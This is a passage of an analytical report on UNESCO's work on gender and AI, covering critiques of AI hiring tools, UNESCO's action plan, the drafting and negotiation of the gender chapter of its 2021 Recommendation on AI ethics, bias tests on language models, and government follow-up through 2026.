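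They argue that the companies wrongly treat gender and race as labels that software can remove from a person's file. In their view, these are systems of power that shape a candidate's experience, manner of speaking and apparent "fit" long before anyone applies, so software that ignores the labels still judges their effects on candidates. They also think an employer that buys such a tool can feel it has dealt with diversity while its workplace stays the same. Finally, a system that looks for an employer's ideal candidate helps create that ideal, since applicants learn to perform for it.

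Drage and Mackereth read advertisements and tested no software, so they can show that the claims are careless, but not how often the tools discriminate. They cite a test by Bavarian Broadcasting, a German public broadcaster, in which glasses, a headscarf or a bookshelf in the background changed the personality scores that Retorio's software gave to actors. The test undermines the claim that the software measures personality, but it did not prove racial bias. Retorio said that it compared average scores between groups and would adjust for any significant differences, which goes further than deleting a label.

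Their strongest point against pymetrics is that its software looked for people who resembled an employer's existing top performers. Pymetrics openly used gender to check its results. But if those top performers were mostly men who thought in similar ways, the four-fifths rule would ensure that enough women passed, and they might be the women who played the games most like those men.

A professional body for human resources offered a reply of sorts to the critique, telling BBC News that AI could counter bias, as Vallance reported in *AI tools fail to reduce recruitment bias* in October 2022. Drage and Mackereth do not deny that the tools may help employers recruit a more diverse staff. In the University of Cambridge's *Claims AI can boost workplace diversity are spurious and dangerous, researchers argue*, Drage complained that companies answer to hardly anyone for how they build and test the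 tools. That matters more if people are slow to notice the bias. *Gender equity in hiring*, a study of a personality-based algorithm, cites research in which people were less likely to see a gender gap as biased when an algorithm, rather than a human, had produced it.

### The action plan

Aseffa warned that it would be too late to deal with gender once AI had boomed, and UNESCO called for a dedicated initiative to be "swiftly created". The initiative would centre on a coalition of companies, governments, universities and campaigners, including young people and the gender experts whom technical projects tend to leave out. A fund would support the work and help poorly financed groups take part.

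The report suggests creating a corps of "translators", people who know enough about both gender inequality and engineering to help each side understand the other. It also suggests a "Gender Equality AI Seal" for organisations that have taken effective action, not just made a pledge. This would cover more than Mark's iGIANT seal, which assesses a company's design process but not the resulting product. The report also recommends research into why earlier efforts on gender and technology failed and what is different about AI.

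None of these items has a named body in charge, a budget or a date. UNESCO leaves priorities, timelines, roles and funding to a later, more detailed plan. Axente thought that UNESCO could bring gender experts and engineers together, but the report does not commit the organisation to doing so. UNESCO would only "explore" the seal and the translators, and "participate in" setting up the fund. These gaps are a serious weakness in a report that calls a funded plan "a critical next step", although a staff division could hardly have promised money that the member states had not approved.

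Smith wanted any company bidding for a public AI contract to complete a gender-specific fairness checklist. This is the most practical proposal, because governments already buy AI and can reject bids that don't include the checklist. UNESCO also asks governments to require disclosure, collect separate data on women and men, and pay for research and scholarships. It mentions a tax on AI firms as a possible way to finance an "Accountability Fund", which would support research and compensate people harmed by AI, but it doesn't suggest a rate.

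Governments would also have to consider women outside the industry. UNESCO cites research by the International Monetary Fund and the Institute for Women's Policy Research that found automation puts women's jobs at significantly higher risk than men's, because women hold most clerical, bookkeeping and cashier jobs. The report recommends retraining for those who lose their jobs.

Secondary schools would teach AI and ethics in science and computing classes. Universities would bring gender studies into technical courses and set up public interest technology clinics, modelled on the law clinics where students work on real cases. They would also work with the communities most affected by AI's harms to study those harms and design systems.

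## The gender chapter of the Recommendation and what followed, 2020 to 2026

While UNESCO's gender division was gathering answers for its report, the organisation's Social and Human Sciences sector was helping a group of outside experts draft the Recommendation. The Director-General had appointed the group in March 2020, and it had 24 members, according to India Education Diary. Between April and September 2020, gender went from a proposed principle to a few scattered paragraphs, and then to its own chapter.

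### From a principle to a chapter

The experts began with UNESCO's *Toward a Draft Text of a Recommendation* (2020), a working document dated 10 April 2020 and paid for by the Japanese government. The report took its argument for a stand-alone principle on gender equality from this document, and the passage it drew on cites *I'd Blush if I Could* in a footnote. An annex of possible principles includes two texts that the report also used as examples: the UN agency heads' call for "gender transformative" programmes and UNI Global Union's principle on bias. A second annex suggests policies, including "incentives, targets and quotas" and the training of gender-sensitive teachers. This list appears to be the advice on digital skills from *I'd Blush if I Could*, but a copying error has put the wrong source beside it.

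The experts did not adopt the principle. Their first draft, UNESCO's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation* (2020), is dated 15 May and has no gender chapter either. None of its 11 policy actions is specifically about gender. The principle of fairness lists gender among the biases to avoid. The draft also recommends that states offer women and girls incentives, mentors and protection from harassment so that they can take part in AI, and a few more paragraphs cover women's jobs, education and research careers.

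The gender chapter first appears in UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), dated 7 September. It is the sixth of ten "policy areas" and has six paragraphs. Under this draft, governments should set aside public money for gender schemes, include a gender action plan in their national digital policies, and consider gender throughout any ethical impact assessment of an AI system. They should also make sure that AI does not widen existing gaps, such as those in pay, company board seats and unpaid care work. Public research money should go to programmes and companies with "clear gender representation", and governments should encourage private funders to follow "affirmative action principles". UNESCO offers to help build a repository of good practice.

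Much of the chapter's wording on women's careers comes from the May version, where states had to carry out the measures only "if feasible", a condition the experts dropped in the September draft. The gender chapter was partly a result of their rearranging the whole text by subject, which also gave the environment, culture and health their own policy areas. But in the September draft the experts also promised "a strong emphasis on issues of gender equality", which they had not done in May, so they had evidently decided to give the subject more weight.

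The Recommendation still did not include gender equality among its ten principles. This matters because the principles apply to everyone who builds, sells or uses AI, whereas the policy areas set out what governments should do. The principles mention women only under fairness, in a list of groups with "specific needs" that also includes different age groups and speakers of different languages. UNESCO's gender division was criticising this kind of placement at the time.

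The environment was given a more prominent place than gender. The April working document had said that most AI ethics texts overlooked the environment, much as the report would later say of gender, and had proposed it as one of three "foundational values" from which the principles should follow. By September the environment was both a value and a policy area.

### What the negotiations changed

Member states received the September draft for written comments, and their representatives negotiated the text in 2021. The version they agreed on 25 June, UNESCO's *Draft Text of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), differs from the earlier draft on several points that concern gender:

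| Subject | September 2020 | June 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotypes and bias | Keep them out of AI systems | Keep them out, and "identify and proactively redress" them |
| Existing gender gaps | Do not make them worse | Do not make them worse, and eliminate them |
| Violence | Against girls, women "and all other types of gender identities" | Against girls, women and "under-represented groups", including online |
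| Standards for datasets | No mention of gender | Should include separating data by gender |
| Women in AI research | A paragraph in the education chapter | The same paragraph, in the gender chapter |
| Grounds of discrimination | Include sexual orientation and gender identity | Include neither, but end with "any other grounds" |
| Status | States should apply the text | States should apply it "on a voluntary basis" |

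The main loss is the wording on sexual orientation and gender identity, which had appeared in the passages on dignity, diversity and fairness. Governments can still rely on "any other grounds" to protect gay and transgender people, but they can now ignore these groups without contradicting the text. The negotiators also removed "sexual life" from the examples of sensitive personal data. The drafts do not show which governments wanted these changes. The resulting chapter is about women and girls, and includes everyone else under the term "under-represented groups".

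The negotiators mostly made the chapter stronger for women and girls. They kept affirmative action, although it is contentious in many countries. The duty to redress bias goes further than the duty to keep it out, because a government has to look for bias before it can correct it. Other additions are unrealistically ambitious. States should now ensure that AI technologies eliminate the gaps on the list, including the unequal division of housework and care, and it is hard to see how any technology policy could do that. One change weakened the treatment of gender. In September the opening section gave gender as an example of the biases that algorithms can reproduce, but by June it referred only to "existing biases".

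The General Conference adopted the Recommendation in November 2021. The gender chapter, by then seven paragraphs long, changed only in grammar and punctuation between June and November.

### Did the report influence the chapter?

It is tempting to credit the report with the chapter. Corat signed the foreword on 26 August 2020, while the experts were revising their text and 12 days before the date on the September draft. The report was meant to improve AI principles, and several of its proposals resemble provisions that states later adopted:

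| Proposal in the report | Final text of the Recommendation |
|---|---|
| A stand-alone principle on gender equality | No; gender is a policy area |
| Impact assessments that cover gender | Yes, but without Gardner's specific tests or a regulator's approval |
| More women in technical and senior posts | Yes, with incentives and affirmative action |
| Separate data on women and men | Yes, as part of standards for datasets |
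| Money for work on gender and AI | Partly; from each state's own budget, not a shared fund |
| Retraining for women who lose their jobs to automation | Partly; for all workers at risk, without singling out women |
| A gender checklist for public contracts | Not in the gender chapter |
| A gender equality seal and a corps of "translators" | Not in the gender chapter |
| Attention to intersectionality | Not by name; the chapter refers to "under-represented groups" |

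The report and the chapter match mostly on general aims. Almost any specialist would have asked for more women in senior posts, and the April working document had already mentioned the shortage of women among developers, researchers and company leaders. The paragraph on women in AI research was in the May version, three months before Corat signed the foreword. The report's more unusual ideas, such as the seal, the translators and the checklist, are missing from the chapter. If the experts had worked closely from the report, at least one of these would probably have appeared there.

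The stated purpose of the Dialogue is weaker evidence than it seems, because UNESCO wanted to help create principles and codes of ethics "within the industry", which is a different task from writing a standard for governments. The dates don't help much either. The report came out in September, so the experts could have used it only if the gender division had shown them a draft. This is quite possible, since the division and the experts' support staff worked for the same organisation, but there is no record of it. UNESCO's September draft credits the Social and Human Sciences sector for its support and does not mention the report. Its preamble lists outside initiatives, including UNI Global Union's principles, but a preamble would not normally list comments from colleagues, so the omission proves little.

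On the stand-alone principle, it was the drafting papers that influenced the report. The experts had already left the principle out of their May version when the gender division published its case for it.

The experts received a great deal of other advice. Their consultation between June and August 2020 drew more than 800 responses online. More than 500 people took part in regional meetings, and about 500 more in workshops. Together they produced over 50,000 comments. UN bodies commented separately, and 37 of them attended an online meeting on 29 July, according to India Education Diary's *UN System wide consultation on Ethics of AI*. UN Women, the UN agency for gender equality, was one of 12 bodies in the group that drafted their joint response, according to the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination. The response, published as the Board's *Input to the UNESCO Ad Hoc Expert Group* (2020),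 is dated 26 August, the day Corat signed her foreword. Any of these participants could have asked for a gender chapter, and UN Women very likely raised the subject.

UNESCO's accounts do not credit the report for the gender chapter. The UNESCO article that India Education Diary reprinted in the summer of 2020 describes the Dialogue and the drafting of the Recommendation as going on "in parallel". A later UNESCO flyer attributes the chapter to the organisation's global priority on gender equality, which dates from 2008 and would have justified a chapter without any new research.

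The best-documented link between Corat's work and the drafters is therefore her earlier project, *I'd Blush if I Could*, which the April working document cites. It reached the expert group before the Dialogue had produced anything. The report may have reinforced the message during the summer, but the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim.

### UNESCO's follow-up

The Recommendation commits UNESCO to developing two tools for governments. The readiness assessment helps a state judge how prepared it is to apply the Recommendation, for example in its laws, schools and technical infrastructure. The ethical impact assessment is for individual AI systems, and it is the tool that should include a "transversal gender perspective", meaning that gender should come up under every heading instead of in a separate section.

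The chapter does not specify what an assessor has to ask. One assessment might compare a system's error rates for women of different ethnic groups, while another might include a single vague question about women's interests, and a government could present either as a gender perspective. Governments can also avoid using the tools. In the September draft, UNESCO promised to support member states in developing a "globally accepted" method of impact assessment. By June 2021, it was promising to support "interested" states in developing "a UNESCO methodology".

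UNESCO also set up Women4Ethical AI, a network of experts. It helps governments and companies ensure that women are equally represented in the design and use of AI, according to *United Nations Activities on Artificial Intelligence (AI) 2024* (2024), a catalogue by ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. The experts also advise on the Recommendation's other chapters. The network is the closest match to the coalition that the report proposed, although it is officially based on the Recommendation.

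The network's main publication is a 58-page *Outlook Study on Artificial Intelligence and Gender*, which UNESCO (2024) produced to track progress on the gender chapter. The study is useful because a voluntary text has little effect if nobody monitors it. But UNESCO is not an independent monitor, because it wrote the chapter's first drafts, promotes the chapter and has an interest in its success. UNESCO's summary of the study calls the chapter "a concrete commitment by 194 Member States", which overstates the commitment, since states agreed to apply the provisions voluntarily.

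### Testing language models for bias

Under the gender chapter, states should find and correct stereotypes in AI systems. UNESCO and IRCAI, a research centre in Slovenia that works under UNESCO's auspices, tested ways of finding such stereotypes in large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Their 2023 paper *I don’t have a gender, consciousness, or emotions*, titled after one of ChatGPT's replies, describes three pilot tests.

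The first test examined a model from OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. The model turns each word into a list of numbers, and words that people use in similar ways get similar numbers. The researchers measured whether words about careers and words about family were linked to different genders, and found a strong and statistically significant link. They found no significant link between gender and school subjects such as mathematics and the arts, but pointed out that this kind of test can confirm a bias but cannot rule one out.

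In the second test, three models completed sentences such as "The woman was regarded as…", and the researchers sorted the results into positive, neutral and negative. OpenAI's older GPT-2 and Meta's Llama 2 produced a larger share of negative sentences than ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. The researchers concluded that human feedback can reduce gender bias, because OpenAI had used people's judgements of ChatGPT's answers to adjust it, while the other two were "raw" models. This is plausible, but the three models also differed in size and training data, so the test does not isolate the effect of feedback. The share of negative sentences about women also does not measure gender bias on its own, because a model might produce just as many about men. The paper does not give the difference between the two.

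For the third test the researchers had ChatGPT write ten stories about a woman or a man, and counted the words:

| Word | Stories about men | Stories about women |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 22 | 12 |
| Resilience | 13 | 5 |
| Knowledge | 8 | 3 |
| Teaching | 7 | 0 |

The counts are too small to establish a pattern. One story about a male teacher could account for all seven uses of "teaching", and many countries associate that job with women. The researchers described these results as preliminary, but they were less cautious in their overall conclusion that modern AI systems "still exhibit significant biases". The first test provides the best support for that conclusion.

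A fuller study, *Challenging Systematic Prejudices* (Van Niekerk et al., 2024), tested GPT-2, ChatGPT and Llama 2 for gendered word associations, negative attitudes and a lack of variety in how the models wrote about different people. Newer models have since replaced all three, and developers train each new model differently. The findings therefore document a problem in models released between 2019 and 2023, but are a poor guide to how models behave in 2026.

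A government that takes the chapter seriously would have to repeat the tests with every important new model. For tests like the first, it would also need access to the model's internal numbers, which companies control even though the Recommendation makes states responsible for correcting bias. IRCAI and UNESCO wanted developers to make their models open so that outsiders could study them, although they accepted that this carried risks.

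### What governments have done

In its working document, UNESCO expected member states to report on their progress about every four years, which would put the first round in about 2025. Governments are likely to report favourably on themselves, so outside surveys are a better guide.

The most useful evidence is the second survey by the Global Center on AI Governance. Its figures mean that in September 2025, almost four years after the Recommendation was adopted, fewer than one in five of the countries surveyed could show that they were acting on gender and AI. Even this may overstate the effect of UNESCO's chapter. A government may have acted because of regional rules or domestic pressure, and a framework that mentions gender may not include a budget or a gender action plan, the two most concrete things the chapter calls for.

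The Gender in Digital Coalition's feminist principles of July 2026 called on governments to make gender equality a core principle of AI governance, returning to an idea that the expert group had dropped in May 2020. UNESCO's own work suggests why campaigners still want this. IRCAI and UNESCO's paper on gender bias opens by quoting the Recommendation's principle of fairness, which applies to companies as well as states, rather than its gender chapter.
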